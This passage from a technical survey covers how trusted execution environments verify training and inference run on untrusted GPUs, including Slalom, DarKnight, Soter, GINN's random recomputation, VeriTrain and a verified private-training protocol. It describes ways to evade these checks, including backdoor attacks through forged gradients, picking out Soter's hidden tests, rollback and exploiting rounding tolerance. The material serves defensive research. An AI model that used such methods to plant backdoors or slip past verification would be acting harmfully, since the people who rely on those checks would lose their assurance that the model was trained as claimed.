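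Because floating-point arithmetic rounds its results, a TEE that checks them must accept small differences, and some forgeries will pass. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (Ji, Mascagni and Li, 2017) analyses a version of the check that draws the random vector r from a Gaussian distribution and allows for rounding. The probability of missing a wrong product then depends on the kind of fault and the precision of the arithmetic. The check is useful against accidental hardware faults, which the paper set out to address. It is weaker against an attacker, who can choose the fault, whereas the bound over a finite field covers every wrong product.

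### Slalom's checks on inference

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) checks inference, the use of a trained model on new inputs. It avoids the rounding problem by converting the network's numbers to integers. It multiplies each weight and input by 256 and rounds to the nearest integer, so 0.3 becomes 77. All checks then use arithmetic modulo the prime 2²⁴ − 3, which is larger than any value the tested networks produced. The rounding lowered the networks' accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

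For each layer, the TEE sends the input to the GPU, checks the product the GPU returns, applies the nonlinear function and sends the result back as the input to the next layer. In VGG16, the nonlinear functions accounted for about 1.5% of the computation, so keeping them in the TEE added little overhead.

A user may send only one input at a time, in which case a layer multiplies a single vector by a matrix. As *Maverick* (2026) explains, Freivalds' check then saves nothing, since multiplying the matrix by r is as much work as the original task. Slalom gets around this because the weights of a finished model don't change. The TEE draws a secret vector s for the layer and computes t = Ws once, in advance. For every later input x and claimed output y, it only has to test whether

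y · s = x · t

where the dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this takes 2,000 multiplications instead of a million. The TEE also no longer needs to hold W, which cut the memory for VGG16 from 550 MB to 36 MB on a processor that reserved 128 MB for enclaves.

The same s can be reused because the GPU never sees it. According to Tramèr and Boneh, reusing s for n checks raises the error bound by at most a factor of n. They ran two checks per layer with random numbers between −2¹⁹ and 2¹⁹, so an operator had less than one chance in 22 billion of getting a wrong answer past the checks in a 50-layer network.

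Slalom processed 6 to 20 times as many inputs per second as a system that ran everything in the enclave. The gain was smaller for MobileNet, which is designed to do little arithmetic per layer and so has less work to move to the GPU. An unprotected GPU was still at least 50 times as fast as the enclave.

The split suits language models less well. Their attention layers compare every word fragment in a text with every earlier one, so the intermediate matrices grow with the square of the text's length. Softmax, the nonlinear function in these layers, also computes an exponential for each entry. Chen and colleagues found that, in a Slalom-style split of a model with 8 billion weights, moving these matrices between GPU and TEE and computing softmax in the TEE were major parts of the running time for long prompts. They therefore moved softmax to the GPU too and devised a separate check for its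 exponentials. With prompts of 6,000 fragments, their system produced its first output 2.6 to 3.4 times as fast as the Slalom-style split. Training also processes long texts in parallel, so it would have the same bottleneck.

### From inference to training

Training changes the weights at every step, so a precomputed t = Ws is out of date after one update. The backward pass also adds two matrix products per layer, one for the gradient with respect to the layer's weights and one for the gradient with respect to its inputs, which the program passes back to the previous layer.

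Checking a product without precomputation seems manageable, judging by the number of multiplications. For a layer with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and a batch of 128 examples, the forward product takes 128 million multiplications. Checking it takes about 1.26 million: a million for Ws and 128,000 each for X(Ws) and Ys. That is about five times as many as with a precomputed t, but only 1% as many as the product itself takes. The two backward products are the same size and can be checked with the same number of multiplications. A larger batch spreads the work of computing Ws over more examples, which is why Tramèr and Boneh suggest very large batches.

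The number format is a harder problem. A fixed scale works badly for training because weights change considerably in size. With Slalom's factor of 256, every number smaller than about 0.002 in magnitude rounds to zero, and gradients are often smaller than that. A more flexible scale would help, but Tramèr and Boneh left training as an open problem.

The TEE also has to receive every matrix it checks and compute the nonlinear functions in the forward and backward passes, and a faster check doesn't shorten either task. In *GINN*, Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin (2022) judged that random matrix checks gain too little for large training runs, and made them optional in a scheme that repeats randomly chosen steps.

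Slalom's method of hiding data from the GPU fails in training as well. The TEE adds secret noise z to an input x, receives W(x + z) from the GPU, and subtracts a precomputed Wz to recover Wx. Training changes the weights W at every step, so the TEE would have to compute a new Wz inside the enclave each time, which is the same multiplication that Slalom offloads to the GPU.

### DarKnight's redundant equation

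DarKnight keeps training data secret without precomputing anything, by spreading the work over several GPUs. The TEE mixes a small group of inputs with random noise in different proportions, and sends each GPU one mixture. Because matrix multiplication is linear, the GPUs' results mix the corresponding outputs in the same proportions, and the TEE can separate them by solving a set of equations. If the TEE sends one more mixture than it needs, it can use the extra equation to check the GPUs' results.

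Suppose a layer has the single weight 3, the private input is x = 2 and the noise is z = 5. The TEE sends out three mixtures:

| GPU | Mixture | Value sent | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x + z | 7 | 21 |
| 2 | x + 2z | 12 | 36 |
| 3 | 2x + z | 9 | 27 |

Subtracting the first result from the second gives 15, the weight times the noise. Subtracting 15 from 21 leaves 6, the weight times the input, which is the answer the TEE needs. The third result should then be 2 × 6 + 15 = 27, and it is. If GPU 2 returns 39 instead of 36, the same steps give 18 and 3 for the two products, so the third result should be 2 × 3 + 18 = 24. The mismatch with the actual 27 shows that at least one GPU returned a wrong number, but not which one.

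The real system draws new secret proportions for each group of inputs and does its arithmetic modulo the prime 2²⁵ − 39. On Hashemi and colleagues' hardware, groups of four inputs worked best because larger groups overflowed the enclave's memory.

The backward pass needs another trick because each input now comes with its own gradient signal from the layer above. The TEE needs only the sum, over the group, of each signal times its input, and it picks the proportions so that the noise cancels in that sum. If the signal in the example is −4, GPUs 1 and 2 multiply it by the mixtures they already hold and return −28 and −48. Twice the first result minus the second is −8, which is −4 times the private input of 2.

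The redundant equation tests whether the GPUs' results are consistent with one another. If all three GPUs in the example use a weight of 4 instead of 3, they return 28, 48 and 36. From these, the TEE calculates 20 for the noise and 8 for the input, and the third equation holds, since 2 × 8 + 20 = 36. DarKnight keeps the weights outside the enclave and has the GPUs apply each update, so an operator who controls every GPU could change the weight this way. Freivalds' check would detect the change even with a single GPU, provided the TEE uses its own copy of the weights.

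Hashemi and colleagues therefore assume that an intruder controls some of the machines but not all. With K inputs in a group and up to M colluding GPUs, the system needs at least K + M + 1 GPUs, so four inputs and two colluding GPUs require seven. They suggest renting GPUs in different regions or from different cloud companies to make collusion less likely. A customer who suspects the cloud operator would need to use different companies, because one operator can coordinate all its own GPUs.

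DarKnight trained three image classifiers 6.5 times as fast on average as an enclave alone. Three unprotected GPUs were 24 to 41 times faster than DarKnight. The GPUs' arithmetic took only 4 to 6% of DarKnight's running time, and most of the rest went on nonlinear functions and data transfers, so faster GPUs would hardly shorten a run. These timings also omit the redundant equation, because in the set-up Hashemi and colleagues describe for their training tests, two inputs and one noise vector occupy all three GPUs.

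### Soter's hidden tests

A TEE can also test a GPU with inputs whose correct outputs it already knows. *Soter* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system for companies whose models run on customers' devices. Whenever the TEE sends real data to the GPU, it mixes in a test input and compares the GPU's output with the known one. The device's operator can watch this traffic, so the tests have to look like real data. Otherwise the operator could return correct outputs for the tests and falsify the rest.

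Soter prepares ten test values and their answers in advance for each operation on the GPU. It then makes new tests by adding the ten values together in random proportions. Because the operations are linear, adding the ten answers in the same proportions gives the new answer with very little computation, whereas computing it from scratch would mean doing the GPU's work on the slow processor. Shen and colleagues reported that ten tests would expose tampering with a probability of 99.9%.

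That figure assumes that nobody can tell the tests from the data. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) showed in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* that an observer can. Each test looks random on its own, but all of them are combinations of the same ten values. Real data don't share that structure, so someone who records enough traffic can pick the tests out reliably. Preparing more values in advance, or combining a random subset each time, delayed the attack but didn't stop it. They demonstrated the attack in a simulation of Soter's protocol with artificial data, not on a working device. The weakness is in the mathematics of the tests, so it would remain even if the TEE itself were perfect.

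Any test that the GPU can see must therefore be new, use randomness that earlier tests don't reveal, and be indistinguishable from the real work. Soter's tests were new each time, but they came from a small fixed set of secrets. Slalom also reuses precomputed secrets, but with less risk, because its secret vector stays in the TEE and every product the GPU returns is subject to the check. The GPU receives only real work, so the operator has no separate tests to look for.

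## Random recomputation of training steps

Checking every matrix product still requires the TEE to do work at every training step. In 2020, Asvadishirehjini and colleagues proposed leaving most steps unchecked. Their system, first called GOAT and published in revised form as GINN in 2022, lets an untrusted GPU do the training while the TEE secretly picks a random sample of steps and repeats them in full. If an operator forges many steps, the TEE will almost certainly repeat at least one of them and reject the run.

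### How GINN runs a training step

The customer first attests the SGX enclave and sends it a key for the dataset. The TEE decrypts the data, checks that nobody has altered them, gives the GPU an unencrypted copy and draws the starting weights at random. Every training step then goes as follows:

1. The TEE sends the GPU random seeds for the step. One seed determines which examples form the batch. Others control random choices within the layers, such as dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training.
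2. The GPU runs the forward and backward passes and returns the gradients.
3. The TEE clips the gradients, which means that it cuts any that exceed a fixed limit back to that limit.
4. The TEE updates the weights with the clipped gradients and saves a snapshot outside the enclave, with an authentication tag.
5. With probability p, the verification rate, the TEE adds the step to a queue for recomputation.

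To recompute a step, the TEE loads the snapshot from just before it and regenerates the batch and the other random choices from the seeds. It then runs both passes itself and compares its gradients with the ones the GPU returned. This covers the nonlinear functions as well as the matrix products. (The TEE can also use Freivalds' check for the products in these steps, which made a step about 2.2 times as fast for two VGG networks and 1.2 times as fast for two ResNets.)

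The GPU continues training while the TEE checks a step, so it may have run many more steps from a forged result by the time the TEE detects the forgery. However, the TEE signs the final model only if it has found no deviation in the run.

The TEE issues the seeds, so the operator can't choose a harmful batch order. The TEE also has to keep secret which steps it will recompute until the GPU has returned the gradients, because an operator who knew in advance would forge only the other steps.

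The signed message contains a hash of four items: the hash of the final weights, the hash of the dataset, a version number and the customer's public key. Unlike the training certificate described earlier, it leaves out the settings, including the verification rate. A run with p set to zero would produce a message of the same form, so an outside verifier would have to find the rate in the measured code.

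### The chance of catching a forgery

Suppose the operator forges m steps. The TEE chooses each step independently with probability p, so it misses any one forged step with probability 1 − p and misses all of them with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. The probability that it recomputes at least one is therefore:

Pr[detection] = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

To reach a detection probability of 0.999, the TEE needs a rate of at least p = 1 − 0.001^(1/m):

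| Forged steps (m) | Verification rate needed for 99.9% detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 5 | 75% |
| 70 | 9.4% |
| 280 | 2.4% |
| 2,540 | 0.27% |

The formula doesn't depend on the length of the run, so the operator gains nothing by hiding the same number of forgeries in a longer run. But the customer has to recompute more steps in a longer run. Checking 2.4% of a million steps takes 24,000 recomputations.

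Theorem 1 in Asvadishirehjini and colleagues' paper starts from a different assumption. In a run of B steps, it gives each step an independent probability c of being corrupt. The TEE checks Bp steps, rounded up to a whole number, and each check finds an honest step with probability 1 − c. If q is the detection probability the customer wants, the theorem's condition is:

p > (1/B) × (log(1 − q) / log(1 − c) − 1)

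The two approaches nearly agree when an attack corrupts many steps. If 280 steps in a run of a million are expected to be corrupt, Theorem 1 gives a rate of 2.47% and the formula above gives 2.44%.

Theorem 1 can give impossible verification rates when m, the expected number of corrupt steps, is small. If one corrupt step is expected in a run of a million, the theorem requires a rate of 6.9 for a 99.9% chance of detection, but a probability can't exceed 1. The theorem assumes that steps are corrupted at random, so 37% of such runs contain no corrupt step for the TEE to find. A real attacker who needs one forged step will forge exactly one. The TEE catches it with probability p, the verification rate, so p must be 0.999 to give a 99.9% chance of detection.

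In the 2020 version, Asvadishirehjini and colleagues considered an attacker who forges five steps out of 100,000, and wrote that the TEE must recompute about 10% of steps to detect the attack with 99.9% probability. At that rate, the TEE would catch at least one of the five forged steps only 41% of the time. They had taken the 10% from a chart for much longer runs, in which the same proportion of forged steps comes to dozens. The 2022 version instead uses an example with 70 forged steps out of a million, for which 10% is enough.

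The formula also assumes the operator gets only one attempt. GINN keeps its snapshots outside the enclave, so an operator could work out which steps the TEE is recomputing by watching which snapshots it reads. If the system allows rollback, the operator can stop the machine before the comparison finishes and try again, hoping the TEE doesn't pick the forged step this time. At a rate of 2.4%, getting 280 forged steps through would take about seven restarts on average. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues leave rollback to other work, and a system that can recover from crashes would need something like the monotonic counters described earlier.

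### Why GINN clips the gradients

Verifying 99.9% of training steps would mean repeating almost the whole run inside the TEE. Random recomputation is therefore useful only if an attacker must tamper with more than one step to succeed, but in ordinary training one step can be enough.

In the earlier four-block example, the weight is 2.892 before the last update and the learning rate is 0.05. An operator who wants the final weight to be −10 can return a gradient of 257.84, because 2.892 − 0.05 × 257.84 = −10. The same calculation works for every weight in a large network, so the operator could train a backdoored model privately and swap it in at the last step.

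Now suppose the TEE clips gradients at 5. One update can then move the weight by at most 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, and the operator needs at least 52 forged steps to get from 2.892 to −10. With 52 forged steps, a verification rate of about 12% is enough for 99.9% detection. More generally, if the attacker has to move a weight by a distance D, and the learning rate is α and the clipping limit is c, the number of forged steps satisfies:

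m ≥ D / (αc)

This holds for the simple update rule, but many training programs add momentum, which carries part of each update into the next ones. A forged gradient therefore keeps moving the weights for several steps after the operator sends it. GINN's runs on small photographs used momentum.

The formula requires D, the smallest change to the weights that plants a working backdoor. Nobody knows D, so Asvadishirehjini and colleagues attacked their own system and counted the steps the attack took.

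### Backdoor attacks on small image sets

The experiments began with three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (traffic signs) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). The simulated attacker trains honestly for the first 20%, 50% or 90% of the run, then fills part of each batch with images that contain a trigger and carry the wrong label. Once the backdoor works often enough, the attacker returns to honest training, and resumes the poisoning if the backdoor weakens too much.

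The attacks used six triggers. The most effective was a large patch in several colours. Another was a smaller pair of marks in the corners, and the other four changed the whole image, for example by turning it grey or applying an Instagram filter. These four took many more training steps, because the network had to learn to produce different outputs for two images that differ only in tone.

The attack's success also depended on its timing. If the attacker started too early, the network hadn't yet learned its normal task, and later honest training tended to erase the backdoor. Late in the run, the learning rate had fallen so far that each forged step moved the weights very little. Attacks spread over randomly chosen steps failed altogether.

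Asvadishirehjini and colleagues ran more than 600 attacks and based their results on the 267 that produced a good model with a working backdoor: 124 on GTSRB, 94 on CIFAR-10 and 49 on MNIST. A model had to reach 95% accuracy on clean images (90% for CIFAR-10) and give the attacker's answer on at least 85% of images with the trigger. Leaving out failed attacks is reasonable, since they pose no threat, but the 85% threshold also excludes partial successes, which may have taken fewer steps. These would still be dangerous if, for example, a backdoor made a car misread half of the stop signs with the trigger.

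A customer has to base the verification rate on the successful attack with the fewest forged steps, not on the average attack. In the paper's charts of required rates, the axes run to about 4% for MNIST, 6% for GTSRB and 20% for CIFAR-10. A rate of 20% corresponds to an attack with only 31 forged steps.

### The ImageNet attacks

The largest test used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and ResNet34, a network with 21 million weights. The team retrained only the last five layers, which hold about 10 million of those weights, for 30 epochs. The attack began in the third epoch and added the trigger to half of the images in each batch. Its goal was to make the network assign images with the trigger from 10 or 50 classes to one wrong class.

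| Classes attacked | Clipping limit | Forged steps | Accuracy on clean images | Success with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 or 5 | 280 | 71% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 2,540 | 57% | 99% |
| 50 | 2 or 5 | 181 | 71% | 93% |
| 50 | 0.0005 | 1,380 | 57% | 92% |

The tightest limit multiplied the number of forged steps by eight or nine. Detecting even the shortest attack, with 181 steps, requires a verification rate of just under 4%. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues concluded that attacks on large models need so many steps that a low rate will catch them.

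The results for limits of 2 and 5 are identical, which suggests that neither limit affected the attack. The simulated attacker computed real gradients on tampered batches, and real gradients are usually much smaller than 2. An attacker who controls the GPU could instead return any numbers the TEE will accept.

The paper describes clipping as forcing gradients into a narrow interval. If the limit applies to each number separately, a limit of 5 with the experiment's starting learning rate of 0.05 lets one forged step move every weight by 0.25. In layers of this size, weights typically start at around 0.02. An operator could therefore overwrite all the retrained layers in a single step, and the TEE would detect this only if it selected that step for recomputation. With a limit of 0.0005, one step can move a weight by only 0.000025, so a change of 0.02 takes 800 steps. If the limit instead applies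 to the combined size of all the gradients, as it does in some training programs, a limit of 5 is much stricter.

The counts of 280 and 2,540 come from one method of attack and don't set a minimum for others. *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, the 2026 protocol for private training, later confirmed how much the method matters. It tested forged gradients that pull the weights directly towards a model the attacker has trained separately, to recover the accuracy lost to privacy noise. In one setting on CIFAR-10, 120 forged steps raised accuracy from 72% to 85% when the attacker aimed at the final version of the other model. Aiming at the nearest intermediate version with the same number of steps gave only 73%, so a defender who had tried only that method would have judged 120 forged steps harmless.

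### What clipping costs an honest customer

Tight clipping by itself lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet by about 11 percentage points. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues measured this by training honest models in the same way as the attacked ones, which reached about 72% with a clipping limit of 5 and about 61% with a limit of 0.0005. The drop in the ImageNet table is larger, from 71% to 57%, because both figures come from attacked models, and the attacks lowered accuracy by another one to four points.

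Training without clipping was unstable and ended at 1% accuracy. Mild clipping can therefore help an honest run, but it may be too loose to prevent a one-step attack.

Tight clipping did almost no harm on CIFAR-10. The team trained 30 honest models with a deeper network, ResNet56, for 200 epochs, using two learning rates and either a clipping limit of 0.001 or 0.0005 or no clipping. With the higher learning rate of 0.1, the clipped models finished close to the unclipped ones.

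Asvadishirehjini and colleagues suggest that clipping won't harm accuracy as long as the limit isn't much smaller than the learning rate, but their own results don't fit this rule well. On CIFAR-10, a limit of 0.0005 was 200 times smaller than the learning rate and didn't noticeably reduce accuracy, whereas on ImageNet the limit was 100 times smaller and accuracy fell by 11 points. The number of epochs may explain the difference, since a network that can take only tiny steps needs more of them, and the ImageNet runs were short. If so, a customer could recover some of the lost accuracy by training for longer, but there would then be more steps to recompute.

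### When recomputation becomes the bottleneck

Asvadishirehjini and colleagues claimed that GINN was 2 to 20 times as fast as training entirely inside SGX. They measured how fast the enclave could process training steps, not how long complete runs took, and reasoned that recomputing a fraction p of the steps makes training about 1/p times as fast.

That reasoning works only until the GPU becomes the limit. For ResNet34, the GPU trained on about 60 images per second and the enclave on about 1.5. When the TEE recomputes a fraction p of the steps, it has to process 60p images per second to keep up with the GPU:

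60p ≤ 1.5, so p ≤ 0.025

Recomputation can run alongside training without slowing it at rates up to 2.5%. At a higher rate p, the recomputation queue grows, and the whole system can train on only 1.5/p images per second. At 10%, this is 15 images per second, ten times the enclave's speed but a quarter of the GPU's. Lowering the rate below 2.5% doesn't make training any faster, because the GPU is already running at its full speed, 40 times that of the enclave.

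The 280-step attack requires a rate of 2.4%, just below this threshold. The 181-step attack requires a rate above it, which would limit training to about 40 images per second.

These estimates leave out the work the TEE does at every step, whether or not it recomputes the step. If each of ResNet34's 21 million weights takes four bytes, a full set of gradients occupies 84 MB. The TEE has to receive the gradients, clip them, update the weights and save a snapshot, in an enclave with about 92 MB of protected memory. A large batch makes this easier because the GPU spends longer on each step and returns gradients less often.

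*A Survey of Secure Computation Using Trusted Execution Environments* (2023) reports speedups of 2 to 20 times for GINN and an average of 6.5 times for DarKnight. The figures aren't directly comparable, because DarKnight's comes from timed training and GINN's is extrapolated from the speed of single steps.

GINN's speeds come from older hardware, an Intel Xeon E3 processor and an NVIDIA Quadro P5000 graphics card. On newer machines, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* found that fine-tuning language models inside a CPU-based TEE took only 8 to 9 times as long as on the GPU. By the same reasoning, this smaller slowdown raises the threshold from 2.5% to about 11 or 12%. Sampling has stayed in use. The same paper mentions TrustFL, which samples GPU computation in a similar way, and AFTUNE, which spot-checks outsourced fine-tuning.

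### VeriTrain and the lazy trainer

A TEE can also check the weights for signs of cheating, without repeating any of the training. *VERITRAIN* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) describes a system for catching a cloud company that charges for 100 epochs of training and does only ten. This company cheats only to save computing time, not to plant a backdoor.

VeriTrain's TEE receives a copy of the weights after each epoch and applies two tests to the changes between copies. The first uses an autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The verifier trains the autoencoder on changes from honest runs, so the autoencoder reconstructs similar changes well and unfamiliar ones badly. A large reconstruction error suggests that the trainer made up the weights. In tests, this method caught trainers who copied weights from a different task, and trainers who ran ten honest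 epochs and filled in the rest with random numbers.

A cleverer trainer can fit a smooth curve to each weight's first ten values and extend it to 100. The resulting changes look realistic enough to pass the first test, but they are smoother than in real training, where randomly picked batches make the weights jitter. The second test measures this by applying a standard statistical test to the sequence of changes in each weight and comparing the overall pattern of results with that of an honest run. The extended curves were at least three times as far from the honest pattern as other honest runs were.

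Zhang and colleagues also tried to fool their own system. They adjusted fabricated changes to minimize the autoencoder's error, and the result passed the first test more easily than real training did but failed the second. They didn't build an attack on both tests together, and argued that a trainer who wants to save effort has little reason to try.

VeriTrain's threat model explicitly excludes backdoors because planting one takes extra work. An operator who trains for all 100 epochs on tampered data produces weights through real training, with the usual jitter, and the two tests check only for these. VeriTrain could therefore accept a backdoored model as evidence of honest effort.

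GINN was designed to catch an operator who is willing to do extra work to sabotage the model, but it should also catch one who skips work. An operator who skips 90% of a 10,000-step run has to invent gradients for 9,000 steps. Verifying a random 0.1% of steps would catch this with a probability of 99.99%.

VeriTrain's advantage is that its TEE needs only one set of weights per epoch and never repeats a training step. Its tests took about four minutes inside SGX for models with roughly 80,000 trainable weights, and Zhang and colleagues found that a sample of 5% of the weights was enough to tell honest runs from false ones. But the verifier must first prepare a separate autoencoder and honest reference runs for each combination of network and dataset. The verifier's data need not be identical to the customer's, since honest training on location records from London passed tests built on records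 from Los Angeles. To check the training of a new kind of model, the verifier would still have to train one itself first.

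## Rounding differences and the tampering they can hide

When GINN's TEE recomputes a step, its gradients rarely match an honest GPU's exactly, because CPUs and GPUs round differently. The TEE therefore has to accept small differences, so an attacker can make small changes to the gradients without being detected.

### Why honest machines disagree

Floating-point arithmetic rounds after each operation, so the order of additions can change a sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100 + 0.4 is 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 is 100.8, which rounds to 101.

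*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example in which the order of addition changes a rounded sum. Adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in 32-bit arithmetic and rounding the sum to 16 bits gives 23.390625 in one order and 23.375 in another. The 32-bit sums differ only in their last digits, but the true sum lies almost exactly halfway between these two neighbouring 16-bit numbers, so one sum rounds up and the other rounds down.

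A large matrix product contains millions of sums, each with hundreds or thousands of terms. A GPU splits the work among parallel threads and combines their partial results, and different GPU models split it differently. NVIDIA's matrix library has many routines, called kernels, for computing the same product. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the library chooses a kernel based on the GPU model and the shape of the matrices, so two GPU models may add the same numbers in different orders.

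The individual operations can differ too. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), a report on a language model whose training anyone can repeat, gives the example of a × b + c. Some programs compute it with a single instruction that rounds once, while others multiply, round, add and round again. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) found in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* that the matrix circuits in AI chips don't follow the usual standard for floating-point arithmetic, so the same instruction gives different results on different GPU generations.

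Fixing the random seed doesn't remove these differences, and different types of GPU may not produce the same random numbers from the same seed. Srivastava and colleagues found that five types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical numbers from one seed only for lists of up to 40,960 numbers. The researchers could repeat a training run exactly on one type of GPU, but the same run on another type produced different weights.

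### How an attacker can use the tolerance

Suppose the TEE recomputes the gradient on some steps and accepts any result within a distance τ of its own. An attacker who always shifts the gradient by slightly less than τ passes every check, so checking more steps doesn't help. If the attacker shifts every gradient in the same direction, the shifts over T steps add up to almost T × τ.

It is also hard to choose a good value for the tolerance τ. *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, the 2026 protocol by Li Ge, Wenjie Qu and colleagues, relies on measurements of honest runs, in which the GPU and the TEE differed very little on most steps but about ten times as much on a few. If τ were set for the typical step, these larger differences would stop honest runs. Raising τ to allow them would give an attacker far too much room to tamper on all the other steps.

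*TAO* (2025), a system for checking neural networks without trusted hardware, uses rounding theory and measured errors to limit the rounding differences allowed for each type of operation. Ge and colleagues instead record the differences they tolerate in what they call ledgers and limit how much can accumulate.

### Private training and the dishonest trainer

Ge and colleagues designed their protocol for differentially private training. A training method is differentially private if adding or removing any one record barely changes the probability of any outcome. Formally, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models, the method A must satisfy

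Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

where a smaller ε means stronger privacy and δ is a small extra allowance.

DP-SGD, the standard method for differentially private training, clips each example's gradient to a maximum length C, averages the clipped gradients over the batch and adds random noise. The noise hides any one person's contribution but makes the model less accurate. A company that has promised its users privacy therefore has a reason to secretly reduce the noise.

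In this protocol, the company is the attacker. It controls the GPU and the training data, but it can't interfere with the CPU-based TEE, which adds the noise and updates the weights. The company can still cheat by forging gradients.

### What the TEE checks at each step

A training step goes as follows:

1. The GPU computes the gradient of each example in the batch, clips it to length C and sends the TEE the average.
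2. The TEE measures the length of this average. An average of gradients no longer than C can't itself be longer than C, so the TEE stops the run if the length exceeds C by more than 0.01%, a margin for rounding.
3. The TEE decides at random, with probability p, whether to recompute the step.
4. The TEE adds the noise, updates its weights and sends the GPU the seed for the noise, so that the GPU can update its own copy.

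The norm check in step 2 takes little compute, so the TEE runs it on every training step. As in GINN, the GPU has to submit its gradient before an attacker can find out whether the TEE will recompute it, and recomputation runs in the background. The GPU also receives the noise only after submitting, so an attacker can't adapt a forged gradient to the noise.

To check a step, the TEE recomputes the average gradient in 32-bit arithmetic and calculates the discrepancy:

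z = ‖g(GPU) − g(TEE)‖ / C

The double bars stand for the length of the difference, so a discrepancy of 0.01 is 1% of the clipping limit. What happens next depends on its size. These are the limits for RoBERTa, a language model used here to classify text:

| Result of the check | What the TEE does |
|---|---|
| 32-bit discrepancy of at most 0.0016 | Adds it to a running total, and stops the run if the total exceeds 0.088 |
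| Larger 32-bit discrepancy, but at most 0.01185 in 64-bit arithmetic | Adds one to a counter, and stops the run if the count exceeds 25 |
| More than 0.01185 in 64-bit arithmetic | Stops the run at once |

The 64-bit check is for rare honest steps with a large discrepancy. These typically contain an example whose gradient is almost exactly as long as the clipping limit, so a tiny rounding difference changes how much the program clips it. The extra digits give the TEE a more accurate result to compare with. A gradient that passes may still be a forgery, because an attacker can trigger the check deliberately, so the TEE counts these cases.

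In GINN's experiments on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, honest runs had no such outliers, so the TEE skips the 64-bit calculation on this dataset. It accepts discrepancies above the ordinary threshold at most five times in a run, and only if they are no more than twice that threshold.

### The bound on accumulated discrepancy

The ledgers record discrepancies only on the steps the TEE checks, but the attacker doesn't know which steps those will be. The recorded amounts therefore limit what can pass on unchecked steps too. Let G be the sum of all discrepancies within the tolerances over the whole run, on checked and unchecked steps alike. Ge and colleagues prove a bound of the form

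Pr[G > G_max and the TEE accepts the run] ≤ β

For RoBERTa with a verification rate of 10%, G_max is 5.478 and β is 0.05.

If an attacker keeps every discrepancy just below 0.0016, each check adds about 0.0016 to the running total, which reaches its limit of 0.088 after 55 checks, or about 550 training steps. The discrepancies across all these steps add up to about 0.88. An attacker might be lucky and face fewer checks than average, so the paper's formula gives a higher limit of about 1.37, with at most a 0.5% chance that an attacker exceeds it and escapes detection.

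The attacker can also trigger the 64-bit check while staying below 0.01185. If this happens on more than 347 steps, the chance that the TEE counts at most 25 of them is below 4.5%. Since 347 × 0.01185 is about 4.11, the two limits add up to 5.48. The two failure probabilities add up to 5%.

Without the ledgers, the attacker could use the larger allowance on every step. One RoBERTa run, on the question-pair dataset QQP, had 14,210 steps, so the discrepancies could have added up to 168 instead of 5.48.

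The bound applies to any strategy for choosing the gradients, as long as the attacker can't predict the checks. It limits the total distance, but not the harm a given distance can do. To estimate the harm, Ge and colleagues compared small tolerated changes with gradients forged at full strength. The effect on the model was almost exactly proportional to the size of the change, so 5.48 units would have the effect of between five and six fully forged steps. The comparison covered a sample of steps and used the same noise for both changes. With independent noise, the ratio varied by a factor of two to three between seeds.

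The limits also have to be loose enough for honest runs. Ge and colleagues aimed for at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping an honest run by mistake. A new RoBERTa run, which they hadn't used to set the limits, met this target easily. For GPT-2 and CIFAR-10, they checked the limits only on the runs they had used to set them. On GPT-2, the chance of a mistaken stop would exceed the target if honest discrepancies were 30% larger than expected. The limits have to be recalibrated for each new GPU family, and longer runs need higher limits, which weaken the bound.

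### Steering a private model towards a non-private one

The ledgers cover changes small enough to pass a check. The TEE detects a larger forgery only when it recomputes the forged step, so Ge and colleagues had to decide how many forged steps they could tolerate.

In each of the three attacks they tested, the attacker trains a non-private copy of the model, saves it at intervals and uses the saved versions as targets. The target is the version from the same stage of training in the first attack, the version closest to the TEE's current model in the second, and the finished copy in the third. At each forged step, the attacker searches for the gradient of length C or less that moves the TEE's model closest to the target. The attacker also concentrates on the stage of training where a forged step has the most lasting effect, about 20% of the way through for RoBERTa and 10% for GPT-2.

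With ε set to 2 and 50 forged steps, the best of the three attacks improved results by less than one point on every task except Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, where the gain was about 2.3 points. Ge and colleagues therefore chose 50 as the threshold between harmless and harmful attacks. At a verification rate of 10%, the TEE has a 99.5% chance of catching an attacker who forges 50 steps.

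They also tested whether the forged steps exposed the training data, using two methods for inferring whether a given record was in the dataset. On Purchase, one method scored 0.52 for both honest and attacked models and 0.62 for a model trained without privacy protection, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The other method's results were noisier but also showed no clear increase. These tests covered only Purchase and CIFAR-10, not the language models.

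The threshold also depends on the level of privacy. The successful CIFAR-10 attack described earlier used 120 forged steps at ε = 8. At ε = 2, the same number of steps improved accuracy by less than one point. The threshold of 50 comes from tests at ε = 2, so a regulator who permits weaker privacy would need new tests.

On the language tasks, at a verification rate of 10%, the protocol took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than unverified private training on the same GPU, whereas training entirely inside the TEE would take 8.0 to 9.2 times as long. The overhead was low partly because training on these tasks updated only a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA), so the GPU had only small gradients to send. Training all of a model's weights would require much more data transfer at every step.

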